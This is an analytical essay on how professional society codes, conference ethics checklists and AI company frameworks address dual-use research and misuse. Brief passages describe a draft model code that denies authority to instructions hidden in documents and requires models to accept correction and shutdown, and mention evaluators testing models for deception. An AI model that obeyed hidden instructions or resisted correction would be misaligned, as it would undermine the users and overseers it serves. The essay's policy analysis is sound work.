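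Becker's other main objection, which still applies to the final text, is that those responsible for intended harm must ensure that it is justified but do not have to persuade anyone else. Under principle 1.2, a team designing a weapon can approve its own work, whereas a scientist who wants to experiment on people above a minimum level of risk needs approval from an independent board. Becker wanted the code to require outside approval in many cases and to state a test of proportionality, under which the good must outweigh the harm.

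The point about outside approval is persuasive, and it also applies to dual use, where research teams have an interest in judging their own work harmless. Becker goes further and argues that principle 1.2 is an unethical rule that members should challenge under principle 2.3. This argument is less convincing because it assumes that the principle lacks an adequate moral basis, which is the point in dispute.

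ACM's booklet discourages reading principle 1.2 as blanket permission for intentional harm. In one exercise, a programmer, Pat, writes careless guidance software for a bomb meant to destroy missile sites, reasoning that the blast is large and that principle 1.2 allows intentional harm. Students have to search the rest of the code for people and constraints that Pat has overlooked. They may also raise the question of whether Pat should work on the bomb at all, but it is not part of the exercise.

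### Dual use in the wider guidelines

Like the computing societies, other organizations treated harm in general terms. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI and grouped the principles under eleven headings. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents. "Non-maleficence", the duty not to do harm, appeared in 60, and doing good appeared in 41.

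Jobin and colleagues' tally of principles has no entry for dual use. They grouped security, safety, precaution and prevention under non-maleficence, so the figure of 60 combines documents concerned with malicious users and documents concerned with faulty products. The 84 documents did include a report devoted to misuse, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Jobin and colleagues also recorded whom each document addressed. Only one was aimed specifically at researchers, while 24 were written by organisations for their own members, staff or similar groups. The survey reflects thinking about AI ethics around 2019, but the ACM and AAAI codes date from the same period and are still in force.

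### The three test cases

Under the ACM and AAAI codes, the university group that developed the training method would have to think about socially responsible use and potential impacts, but would not clearly have to test for hacking skills before publishing. For the toxic molecules, the reasoning in Quinn's case would support sharing the model only on restricted terms, while the IEEE duty to disclose dangers would support telling somebody about the finding. The codes offer the most guidance on the attack found inside a company. The duty to report major risks would apply, and if the broken cipher were part of society's infrastructure, principle 3.7 would give professionals a reason to develop the missing rules on whom to tell and how long to wait. However, these duties would apply to individual members, not to Anthropic.

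### Complaints and sanctions

All three societies require their members to accept the code. IEEE's *Ethical Guidelines & Policies* explains that every member agrees to the code on joining. AAAI can discipline only its members, and it asks them to consider reporting any breach they recognise. The Executive Council or a committee it appoints may then review the report, and the penalties go up to suspension and expulsion.

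ACM's procedure is more elaborate. Under the version in force in August 2022, the chair of the ethics committee first decides whether a complaint falls within the policy. The society can then offer the member a remedy or open an inquiry, which should take no more than about six months. Possible outcomes include a letter of admonishment, counselling, a ban from conferences or from ACM's publications, suspension and expulsion. The 1992 code provided only for expulsion. A member who disputes the outcome may get a hearing before the ACM Council, where three-quarters of all Council members must agree that a breach more likely than not occurred. Appeals used to go to the president, but ACM has since given them to a separate Appeals Committee.

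Two details make this procedure poorly suited to dual-use harms. Complainants normally have 180 days from the alleged violation to file. The chair can accept late complaints, but misuse of a published method may come to light years later. ACM may also decline a case in which another organisation has "a more substantial interest", as an employer often would.

The IEEE (2022) bylaws allow more time for complaints, up to five years after the conduct, or after its discovery if nobody could reasonably have found out sooner. Anyone may complain about a member, or about a non-member taking part in an IEEE activity. Two-thirds of a hearing board must find a material violation, and two-thirds of the directors must confirm it. The directors can then censure, suspend or expel the member, or take away a senior grade. They may reduce the hearing board's recommended penalty but not increase it.

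But few complaints about dangerous research would reach a hearing. IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report* restricts reviews to conduct clearly connected with the society's own policies, operations or interests. IEEE won't examine matters involving members' employers, or "potential, hypothetical, or future issues", and membership alone doesn't give it jurisdiction. Every report must name an individual. These limits exclude the typical dual-use case, because most worries concern something that might happen and much of the relevant work takes place inside companies. The topics IEEE invites people to report are mainly conference finances, plagiarism and the conduct of its own committees, though they also include serious violations of the code of ethics.

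An IEEE member therefore has a broad duty to the public, but enforcement is mostly confined to the society's internal affairs, which a comparison of the codes' wording alone would not show.

### How many cases there are

In early 2023, when it asked members to comment on a new disclosure policy, Communications of the ACM reported that the society had received five to ten complaints a year under its code since 2018. Two to five of them fell within the code's scope and came with enough evidence to investigate. Comparable figures for AAAI and IEEE do not appear to be public.

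| Type of complaint to ACM | Received per year | Fit to pursue |
|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | 5–10 | 2–5 |
| Harassment | 10–15 | 5–10 |
| Publications, including plagiarism | about 100 | about 35 |

ACM received at least ten times as many complaints about publications as complaints under its general code. Plagiarism is easier to prove than a failure to consider social consequences, and ACM controls its own journals and conferences, so a complainant can expect a result. The publications process covers only ACM's own publications, but ACM may refer complaints about members' work published elsewhere to the ethics committee, so a member who posted a dangerous method on a preprint server could still face a complaint.

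A code can shape decisions that never lead to a complaint, so the low numbers don't prove that the code has no effect. However, an experiment with the ACM code found no such influence on decisions. The figures also don't show whether any case concerned misuse by others. ACM keeps its proceedings largely confidential, partly so that offenders can return to good standing. When its committee proposed disclosing more, a law firm warned that the risk of a defamation claim was "significant".

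Confidentiality makes a code written in general terms harder to interpret. Courts clarify vague laws by publishing their judgments, which show later readers how the law was applied. If ACM has ever decided what "predictable" misuse means in principle 2.9, its members can't learn from the decision and have to rely on the examples of Quinn and Pat instead.

Expulsion is also a weak deterrent for anyone who doesn't need the society. IEEE membership ends automatically if a member hasn't paid the annual dues by 1 March, so a researcher can escape the code by not paying. An academic who depends on ACM conferences has more to lose from a publication ban than an engineer at a company that keeps its results internal.

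The societies may be able to do more to support members who follow a code than to punish members who break it. In 1978, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, IEEE backed Virginia Edgerton, an engineer who lost her job after trying to correct a problem that a new police dispatch system had caused in New York's emergency telephone service. Ten years later, Salvador Castro found a design defect in his company's infant incubators, and the company fired him when he pressed for a repair. The IEEE board voted to support him and to enter his case if it reached court. The 2022 bylaws still allow such help for people who risk their livelihood by following the code, even if their request includes allegations against an employer. However, IEEE's reporting line directs members with concerns about their employer to a lawyer or the employer, and the bylaw provides only that the society "may offer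 support".

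## Codes limited to publication or to one issue

Researchers can give up membership in a professional society more easily than they can stop publishing, because careers in AI depend heavily on papers at a few large conferences. Conferences therefore have more power over researchers than ACM or IEEE has, though only over submitted work. The conferences' ethics codes and checklists cover only publication. Several newer codes, including two from the autumn of 2026, cover only the use of AI tools in research.

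### How publication became the checkpoint

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, AI researchers had hardly any shared rules for publishing work that others might misuse. The company released the model in stages, which gave outsiders some months to study each version before a stronger one followed. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full model in November. But the company had made this decision for only one model, and other laboratories did not have to follow its example.

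The following year, according to *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), the NeurIPS chairs required every paper to include an impact statement, a passage on the work's possible good and bad consequences for society. The chairs wanted researchers to think about "potential nefarious uses" as well as useful products. Reviewers could also flag a paper for a team of ethics experts to examine.

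The compulsory statement lasted one year. After a survey and other consultations, the 2021 chairs concluded that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, and replaced the statement with a checklist. One of its questions was whether authors had discussed negative impacts on society. This discussion could appear anywhere in the paper but now counted towards the page limit, which left less room for the results.

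In the same year the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, published six recommendations on responsible publication, two each for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It recommended, for example, that research leaders review possible consequences early in a project and commend researchers who point out harmful ones. Early review would address the main weakness of checks at publication, which is that the work already exists.

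### What authors wrote in 2020

Ashurst and colleagues gathered the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest consisted of the words "Not applicable". The longest, in the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis.

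About 10% of papers effectively opted out of giving a statement. The rate was 25% for theory and 24% for optimisation, the mathematics behind training a model, but only 2% for applications and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Theory and optimisation made up about a sixth of the conference's papers but, on these figures, roughly two-fifths of the opt-outs.

Those authors broke no rule, since NeurIPS had told them that a statement was unnecessary if their work was very theoretical or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen". For cross-cutting harms this exemption is backwards, because a method with no particular application may serve nearly all of them. Three-quarters of the theorists wrote something anyway.

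The statements leaned towards benefits. On average, they contained synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, and a fifth had no synonym of "negative". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, because an author can describe a benefit, such as a use in healthcare, without any of these words. The most common concerns were privacy, fairness, robustness and safety. The word "malicious" occurred 113 times, so at most 6% of the statements contained it, although some authors will have described misuse in other terms.

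In a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, which Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of respondents spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. Ashurst and colleagues attribute much of this to incentives. NeurIPS set no standard of quality, and researchers may have had reasons to discuss minor risks rather than ones that threatened their own or their employers' interests. NeurIPS also gave little guidance, and some authors seem to have confused the statement with the sections in grant applications that advertise a project's benefits. One year's statements can't show what the requirement would have achieved if NeurIPS had kept it and explained it better.

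### The NeurIPS Code of Ethics

NeurIPS adopted its Code of Ethics in 2023, after several years of work. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, by Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, presented it as an initial version that would change with the field. The code applies only to submitted research, but it is much more specific than the computing societies' codes. Its eight areas of concern are safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias.

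The duties vary in strength by area. On deception, researchers should communicate whether their approach could help with fraud or with impersonating public figures. They need only "consider" whether their technology could injure or kill people. A general clause narrows this gap, because authors should also communicate any known or anticipated consequences of their research, but its effect depends on what they anticipate.

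NeurIPS refuses research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". None of the three computing societies' codes contains such a ban. The words "primary goal" make the ban easy to apply but also easy to avoid. It would clearly exclude a paper on making a warhead more destructive, but probably not one on recognising small vehicles in drone footage, even if an army had paid for the work and planned to use the method for targeting, because the paper's stated goal is recognition.

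NeurIPS also prohibits circulating work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". This ban is too broad to apply literally, because almost any advance in text generation makes some kind of fraud easier, and reviewers would have to reject much of what is submitted.

The safeguards the code calls for on high-risk models can be weak. The example it gives is making users accept a code of conduct before they get access, but users can then break the terms. Authors who expose a flaw in a system should follow the owner's disclosure procedure.

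The same list of measures requires every submission to include enough information for others to reproduce the results. Researchers can meet both demands for a finished model by describing it fully while restricting access to it. The demands conflict when the danger lies in the method, because a description that lets colleagues reproduce the method also lets anyone else use it.

The NeurIPS checklist favours disclosure of new algorithms. Under the 2026 guide, a paper that introduces one should make clear how to reproduce it. Researchers doing foundational work should point out a negative application only if they see "a direct path" to it, and the guide keeps the 2022 checklist's exemption for generic training algorithms. Read strictly, the "direct path" test leaves out most cross-cutting harms, because a general method usually contributes to a crime only through other people's models and products.

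### The rules at other conferences

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scientific society for language technology, has authors complete the *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist* when they submit a paper to ACL Rolling Review. The checklist is based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one but has no exemption for generic algorithms. Its editors encourage researchers doing foundational work to discuss risks if they see a path to any application, good or bad. Kaffee and colleagues note that ACL has also adopted the ACM code of ethics, so its members also have the general duties in principle 1.1.

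Two other large machine-learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, have different rules. ICML made an impact statement compulsory in 2024. If a paper's consequences were the familiar ones for machine learning, authors could use a sentence from the instructions to state that none needed highlighting. ICLR has a code of ethics that draws on ACM's. Authors confirm on submission that they will follow it, but discussing ethics in the paper is optional.

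Suppose the group that invented the hypothetical training method is choosing where to submit its paper. ACL would encourage the group to discuss misuse, NeurIPS might excuse it from mentioning misuse, and at ICML it could copy the standard sentence, even though the method is the same in each case. If the strictest conference rejected the paper on ethical grounds, the group could submit it elsewhere.

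### Whether checklists cover dual use

Kaffee and colleagues wrote *Thorny Roses* partly because they believed existing checklists did not cover dual use. Of the 256 people who took part in their 2022 survey, 48 completed it, most of them academics. Of these 48, 77% thought dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always, and 37.5% felt positive about the support from their institutions.

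The respondents also rated how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse, from 1 to 5. Applications of language technology averaged 4.3 and machine-learning methods for language averaged 3.2. Respondents thus saw less danger in general methods than in finished applications, which fits the pattern of opt-outs at NeurIPS. The evidence is slight, because some of the averages may come from as few as three answers. Also, although not every respondent was worried about misuse (one commented, "Please don't ruin science"), people who already were worried were probably more likely to finish the survey.

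Kaffee and colleagues used the answers to draw up a checklist of eight questions for conferences to add to their own checklists. Authors would state the intended use of their code, data or models, and then say whether anyone could use them for surveillance or military purposes, or to oppress or manipulate people. The remaining questions cover what authors and their institutions have done to prevent misuse.

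NeurIPS mentioned deepfakes in its checklist in 2022, so the belief in 2023 that existing checklists left out dual use was too sweeping. ACL's checklist now contains the phrase "dual use", and the NeurIPS checklist has an item on safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse, but neither includes everything that Kaffee and colleagues proposed.

| Proposed question | ACL Rolling Review | NeurIPS checklist, 2026 |
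|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Included | No direct question |
| Surveillance | Listed as an example of a risk | Listed as an example of a risk |
| Military use | Absent | Absent |
| Oppression of groups | Covered by questions on vulnerable communities | Partly covered, under fairness |
| Manipulation | Disinformation listed as an example | Disinformation listed as an example |
| Resources used to limit misuse | Absent | Absent |
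| Ethics training on misuse | Absent | Absent |
| Ethics board's review of dual use | Only for data collection | Only for research on people |

ACL also uses "dual use" loosely, to cover the benefits and harms of a technology when it works as intended, when it gives wrong results, and when people misuse it. NeurIPS lists almost the same three kinds of harm without calling them dual use. Under ACL's definition, the clinic's translation model that refers to female doctors as men would be a dual-use problem, the kind of case Kaffee and colleagues wanted to exclude. Authors could discuss errors and bias at length and believe they had dealt with dual use, without considering anyone who means harm.

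The questions in *Thorny Roses* have a different weakness. For any general-purpose language model, the answer to every question about harmful uses is yes, so the answers would not distinguish an unusually dangerous model from an ordinary one. Kaffee and colleagues also left out a question about crime because they thought it too broad and partly covered by the others. As a result, none of the questions deals directly with breaking into computers, which is probably the most obvious danger of the hypothetical training method.

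Authors would often have to answer no to the question about ethics boards, for reasons they can't control. Boards in machine learning typically review projects that involve human participants and rarely look at wider effects on society. Kaffee and colleagues included the question partly to start a discussion about institutional support. They see checklists as a starting point and want universities to train researchers and to review dual use themselves.

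### Codes for using AI in research

The newest codes mostly address a different issue, the use of generative AI in research. The *Verona Declaration on the Use of Generative AI in Computing Research* appeared on 10 November 2026. It covers computer science, AI and related fields, in both companies and universities, but is not binding. Its central idea is "epistemic control", meaning that researchers keep enough understanding and judgement to direct their own work and assess it critically. They may delegate a task to AI only if they can still take meaningful responsibility for it.

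The "dual role" in the declaration means only that computing researchers both build and use generative AI. The risks it describes are mainly risks to science, such as convincing papers with no sound evidence behind them. Neither its statement of purpose nor its five values mentions people using sound results to do harm. The fifth value, under which research should examine "the limitations and risks of its methods and results", comes closest. Someone already concerned about misuse could read it into those words, much as an ACM member can read it into principle 1.1.

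The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), which advise researchers, research organisations and funders, reached their fourth edition in October. The Commission calls it the most comprehensive update so far in its notice, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026). The new edition covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy, and gives more detailed guidance on AI in peer review and in judging funding proposals.

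In the introduction, the Commission warns of "the risk of misuse", by which it means researchers using AI tools in ways that "erode sound research practices". It also mentions the "undesirable transfer of critical technology and intellectual property", a security concern, but it connects this with the proprietary nature of some AI tools, not with what someone might do with a published finding. The previous edition, from May 2026, had a principle of accountability for research that extended to its "wider societal impacts". A duty to consider misuse could follow from that principle, but the principle does not state one.

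The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a code for mathematicians endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, calls for action on the challenges that arise when researchers use AI in mathematics. These challenges are separate from the older question of whether a mathematician should publish a fast factoring algorithm that breaks common encryption.

Researchers understandably wrote these codes first, because invented references and overloaded reviewers already harm researchers themselves, whereas misuse mostly harms other people and may come years later. A code about using AI tools can reasonably leave out misuse by others if another code covers it. But words like "misuse" and "responsible" could mislead a department into thinking that adopting such a code deals with the ethics of AI research in general.

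### The test cases under these codes

If the university group submitted its training method to NeurIPS, what it had to disclose would depend largely on what it had noticed. It could rely on the exemption for generic algorithms and write nothing if it had never tested for hacking skills, but if it had noticed its models getting better at finding software flaws, the ethics code would call for it to communicate that consequence. Neither the code nor the checklist requires a test, so in this respect the group has an incentive not to run one. If the group also released a trained model, the checklist item on safeguards would apply, since NeurIPS gives pretrained language models as its example of a high-risk release, but the published method would still have no safeguards.

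The conference rules suit the toxic-molecule experiment much better. The danger is specific and foreseeable, and the researchers could restrict access to the model. The ban on research into more lethal weapons would probably not apply, as long as the purpose was to warn people. The standing version of the NeurIPS code lists the 2022 paper on the experiment as further reading on dual use. But the researchers published it in a journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, so no AI conference had any say over how much they disclosed.

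The NeurIPS rule on security flaws applies only to submitted papers, so it did not cover the attack on HAWK, which Anthropic published directly. If Anthropic had submitted the attack to NeurIPS, the rule would have required it to follow the disclosure procedure of the system's owner. That is workable for a candidate standard with a known team of designers, but a cipher in everyday use has no single owner, and thousands of organisations would need a warning. The rule also would not restrict what a company does with an unreleased model before it writes a paper.

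The Verona Declaration also bears on HAWK. Its principles can guide confidential research inside companies, with less transparency where there is good reason for it. The researcher who guided Claude Mythos Preview did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, which raises the question of how much epistemic control the researcher had, that is, whether anyone understood the attack well enough to vouch for it. This does not affect whom to warn or how long to wait. An attack on a cipher in everyday use would be more dangerous, even if it were perfectly understood.

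### The case for checking at publication

Despite these gaps, there are good reasons to check research at publication, when outsiders can see the work and object to it. NeurIPS publishes each accepted paper's checklist with the paper. ACL has done the same since its EMNLP 2025 conference, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Readers can therefore compare what the authors wrote about misuse with what later happened, which nobody outside a company can do with an internal review.

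A conference rule also applies to many competing groups at once, so no laboratory loses credit to a rival by running a safety test that every author has to run. The rule covers companies too when they publish. In the data Ashurst and colleagues collected, 39% of the papers had at least one author from industry, and 13% had one from Google. This partly answers the objection that conference codes are only for academics, though the codes don't cover results that companies keep to themselves.

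Conferences can also impose penalties that matter. The standing version of the NeurIPS code only allows the conference to stop authors from presenting a work. Under the 2026 handbook, NeurIPS may investigate a breach at any time, even after publication. It can also revoke a paper's published status, inform the authors' institutions, and share their names with other conferences. For dual-use harms, an open-ended right to investigate is better than ACM's normal limit of 180 days, because misuse of a method may only become apparent long after the conference.

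It is unclear how often NeurIPS would use these powers over misuse. A paper gets an ethics review only if a reviewer or a more senior editor flags it. Ethics reviewers can comment on the paper but can't reject it, and the programme chairs reject papers on ethical grounds only in extreme cases. NeurIPS automatically rejects papers submitted without the checklist, but answering "no" or "not applicable" is generally not a reason for rejection. This leniency probably encourages honest answers, as intended, but it gives authors little reason to think hard about them.

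The check also relies on reviewers having time to notice a danger. The Verona Declaration warns that research output could grow faster than experts can assess it, letting polished but invalid papers through. Overworked reviewers will also miss dangerous papers, because a reviewer who barely has time to check a proof is unlikely to consider how the theorem might be misused.

The more basic difficulty is that ethics review may come too late. NeurIPS allows authors to post their papers online before and during review, so a dangerous method may be public before any ethics reviewer reads it. Rejecting the paper would then deny the authors recognition without withdrawing the method. The threat of rejection could still influence authors before they post anything, but only if they expect reviewers to object. A conference could require authors to assess misuse before they post a preprint, and to confirm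 when they submit that they did so. The assessment could then still change what they release, and the conference could still punish those who skipped it.

A rule that applies only to publication would not cover firms that publish little. Small and medium-sized AI companies commonly told SIPRI (2025) that they seldom gave dual use high priority and felt much less able than the major companies to deal with it. A start-up that builds a molecule generator and sells access to it may never submit a paper, so its researchers would never fill in a conference checklist. Unless they had joined a society with a general code, they would have to follow only their employer's code, if it had one.

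## Codes and commitments inside AI companies and laboratories

Unlike a conference rule, an employer's code can apply to work that is never published. However, AI companies write several kinds of document about responsible behaviour, and most of them do not tell employees how to act. The titles do little to distinguish them. For example, Microsoft uses "code of conduct" both for terms that its customers must accept and for draft rules about its own models.

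### Four kinds of company document

People often confuse the following four kinds of document.

| Document | Audience | Subject | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee code of conduct | Staff | Honesty, conflicts of interest, confidential information | Management and the board |
| Company principles | Staff and the public | Broad values, such as fairness and safety | Management |
| Safety framework | Teams that build and release models | Dangerous abilities of models, and safeguards | The company, sometimes only with the board's approval |
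| Code for models | The models, and the people who train them | How models should answer and act | The company, sometimes after consulting the public |

Microsoft has an example of each. Its staff take training every year on the company's employee code, the Standards of Business Conduct. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, 99% of employees had completed the training's module on responsible AI by the end of 2023. A professional society would struggle to get nearly all its members to take a course. But the figure doesn't measure whether researchers learned how outsiders might misuse their findings.

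A later edition of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes the company's six AI principles as the "north star" of its governance. The principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Safety and security could mean protection against misuse by outsiders or against faulty products, and Jobin and colleagues' survey left the same ambiguity under "non-maleficence". The principles are too broad to guide a researcher's decisions, so Microsoft has built an internal standard on them. It also checks centrally, before a release, that teams have dealt with the risks. Research that never leads to a release may not go through that check.

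Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is more specific. It lists "high-risk capabilities" for the company to track in its models. For each one, staff work out how the harm could come about and plan their tests accordingly. They look for new dangers by talking to outside experts, monitoring incidents and trying to make models misbehave. If a risk threatens neither national security nor public safety on a large scale, Microsoft leaves it to its ordinary governance procedures.

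These frameworks suit general methods better than the NeurIPS checklist does, because testing a model's abilities can reveal a danger that nobody foresaw, whatever the model was trained for. But the test needs a model, so a team could publish a method without testing it. The frameworks also have difficulty with many small contributions, such as the twenty papers on deepfakes, because each may fall below the threshold of large-scale harm.

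### Microsoft's draft rules for models

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a code for models, for consultation. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks the instructions that a model may receive. The code itself comes first, followed by the policies of businesses that build products on the model, and then users' preferences (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). Text on a web page or a message from another AI system has no authority by default. This makes it harder for an attacker to take over a model by hiding instructions in a document.

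Neither businesses nor users can override the red lines in Microsoft's draft code. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that models may not assist a cyberattack, whether by writing exploit code, describing how to break in, planning targets or helping an attacker avoid detection. They also may not help with weapons of mass destruction or produce malicious deepfakes. Models must accept correction and shutdown. If a model could complete a task only by seriously violating the code, it should fail the task.

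These prohibitions are much more definite than principle 1.1 of the ACM code, but they apply to models and create no professional duty for researchers. Suppose a Microsoft researcher discovers a training method that makes models far better at breaking into computers. Under the draft, a finished model should refuse to use that skill for an attacker, but the researcher would not have to assess the method before trying it, warn anyone about it or leave details out of a paper. Other Microsoft rules might require those things, and the company states in the draft that the document does not replace safety, legal or governance processes.

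Breaches by employees and models also differ. An employer can ask an employee who breaks a code what they knew and then discipline them. The company would presumably retrain or withdraw a model that breaks one, and the breach may not be anyone's fault.

The draft also covers less than its title suggests. It applies only to the MAI family, the models that Microsoft develops itself, not to other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. Two features of the same product could therefore follow different rules if they ran on different models. Microsoft is not yet training its models on the draft, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026). The company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026.

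A code for models is easier for outsiders to check than a code for people. Outsiders with access to a model can test whether it refuses to write an exploit, but they can't easily test whether a researcher thought carefully about misuse. Hennis therefore advises businesses to treat the draft as evidence of what Microsoft intends and to compare it with how the models behave.

However, a model that always refused to write exploit code would hinder security teams as well as attackers, because security teams write exploits to find out whether their own systems are vulnerable. A similar objection applies in cryptography, where a rule against attacking ciphers would keep weak ones from being exposed.

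### A small laboratory's norms for its researchers

Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, has written norms that address research itself. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the organisation to consider plausible benefits and risks before running any experiment, and to go ahead only if the benefits "clearly outweigh the harms". Apollo also promises never to "actively train AI models for catastrophically dangerous behavior".

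Both norms apply before there is anything to publish, so they avoid the main weakness of conference review. They also cover work that stays inside the organisation. The first norm is particularly useful for general methods, because it requires researchers to consider the consequences even if they have no application in mind. It is still hard to apply to such methods, since somebody must weigh many small, uncertain benefits against many small, uncertain harms. The norms do not specify who makes that judgement or what happens if a colleague disagrees.

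Apollo's publication rule reverses the presumption of openness at conferences such as NeurIPS. Every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to justify doing so. Under what it calls "differential publishing", Apollo can then share different amounts of its results with different audiences, and it removes sensitive details from what it publishes. This resembles Hagendorff's scale from a bare idea to a finished product, except that Apollo also varies who receives the information.

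Secrecy makes a dangerous result harder to steal, but it also lets fewer people notice a mistake. Apollo aims to give sensitive information to as few people as practical. In a laboratory that followed this norm strictly, the two or three people who knew about a danger might also be the ones with the most to gain from continuing the project.

The norms on conflicts of interest deal with part of this problem. Apollo charges AI companies for evaluating their models, but it refuses payment that depends on the result. It also turns down separate grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from work on that company's models. These rules guard against those financial conflicts, but not against an evaluator's wish to keep a client. Apollo also commits to actions that would prevent a "race to the bottom" in evaluation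 quality, which is a rare case of a laboratory accepting some responsibility for its field.

Apollo Research can revise its norms whenever it likes. It said in an earlier policy that it expected to refine its rules as the young field of AI auditing developed. That flexibility is sensible for a small organisation, but it leaves outsiders relying on Apollo's good faith.

### Weapons and military work

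Companies have revised their rules on military work considerably since the start of 2025. In February of that year, Google removed its list of applications it had promised not to pursue, which included weapons whose principal purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google replaced the list with broader commitments, such as human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. The old pledge had much the same gap as the NeurIPS ban on weapons research, but the new wording also allows Google to build weapons if it judges the project lawful and responsible.

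OpenAI had a general ban on military uses of its models until January 2024. Its usage policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from using its services to develop, procure or use weapons, including conventional ones, and required the company's case-by-case approval for national security and intelligence work.

Anthropic's rules led to a public dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Within nine days after the dispute escalated, the president had banned federal use of the company's models and the military had ordered a transition to other suppliers. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that included stated limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

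Companies seem to agree more about weapons of mass destruction than about ordinary military work. Microsoft's draft would forbid its models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI and Anthropic have banned such help in their usage policies. Some other clauses are too broad to give much guidance. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* for customers prohibits using its AI services "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". Taken literally, this would ban using them for work on a missile or for an accurate report that ruined a dishonest firm.

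Most of these clauses cover what customers may do with a product, while Google's principles cover what the company chooses to build. None of them gives an employee the right to refuse military work.

### Whether one company's rules change anything elsewhere

The dispute with the Pentagon illustrates an objection that the philosopher Rob Reich raised in a 2022 interview with Stanford HAI. Reich argued that a company's ethical standards do not affect whether bad practices happen elsewhere, so society is "no better off for the gold star" that the company earns. Anthropic could refuse to supply a service, but the military could turn to another supplier.

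Reich contrasted AI with gene editing. After Jennifer Doudna and other biomedical researchers agreed to a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos with CRISPR, one scientist edited embryos anyway. Other scientists shunned him, conferences withdrew their invitations, and journals would not publish his work. Reich doubted that an AI researcher would face similar consequences for building, say, a model that purportedly predicts criminality from faces.

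The comparison shows why a profession-wide norm is stronger than one employer's rule. A person who loses a job can often find another, but it is harder to find another profession. Still, the moratorium did not prevent the experiment, and professional disapproval was only part of the scientist's punishment, which also included a prison sentence from the Chinese state.

Reich's conclusion is also too strong when one company is well ahead of the others. If only one laboratory has a model that can find flaws in widely used software, it gives everyone else time to fix them by restricting access to the model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing depended on such a lead. The benefit ends once competitors catch up, but a few months can matter for software repairs.

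A second reply is that company rules cover unpublished work, which a profession may never hear about. Doudna's colleagues could shun the scientist who edited embryos only because they found out what he had done. A rule like Apollo's, under which researchers weigh the risks before they begin, applies even if nobody outside learns of the experiment. This doesn't answer Reich's worry about other companies, but it is a good reason to want both kinds of code.

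### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company that restrains itself while its rivals continue may also decide that it is giving up too much. In 2023, Anthropic promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development of more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and relied more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

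Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. If only the more careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Critics took the change as evidence that Anthropic prioritises the AI race. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the company was accused of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the decision to drop the commitments.

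Anthropic's argument about the effect of pausing alone is reasonable, and it is much the same as Boulanin and colleagues' point that managing AI risk is a collective action problem. But the company already had rivals when it made its promise, so the competition should not have been a surprise. A promise to pause also requires little of a company until models become dangerous enough to trigger it. If a company can withdraw the promise as that point approaches, outsiders have little reason to rely on similar promises from anyone else. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) describes a December 2025 interview in which Suleyman made such a promise, saying that Microsoft would not continue developing a system that might "run away from us".

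In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards that would limit the pace of development (Herrera 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). He also wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states, beginning with shared interests such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. AI executives have suggested that companies would need the US government's consent for any joint slowdown, because competition law might otherwise forbid it. President Trump dismissed the executives' fears as exaggerated. If companies can't slow down alone and the law forbids a joint slowdown, their voluntary commitments can't limit the pace of development without government involvement.

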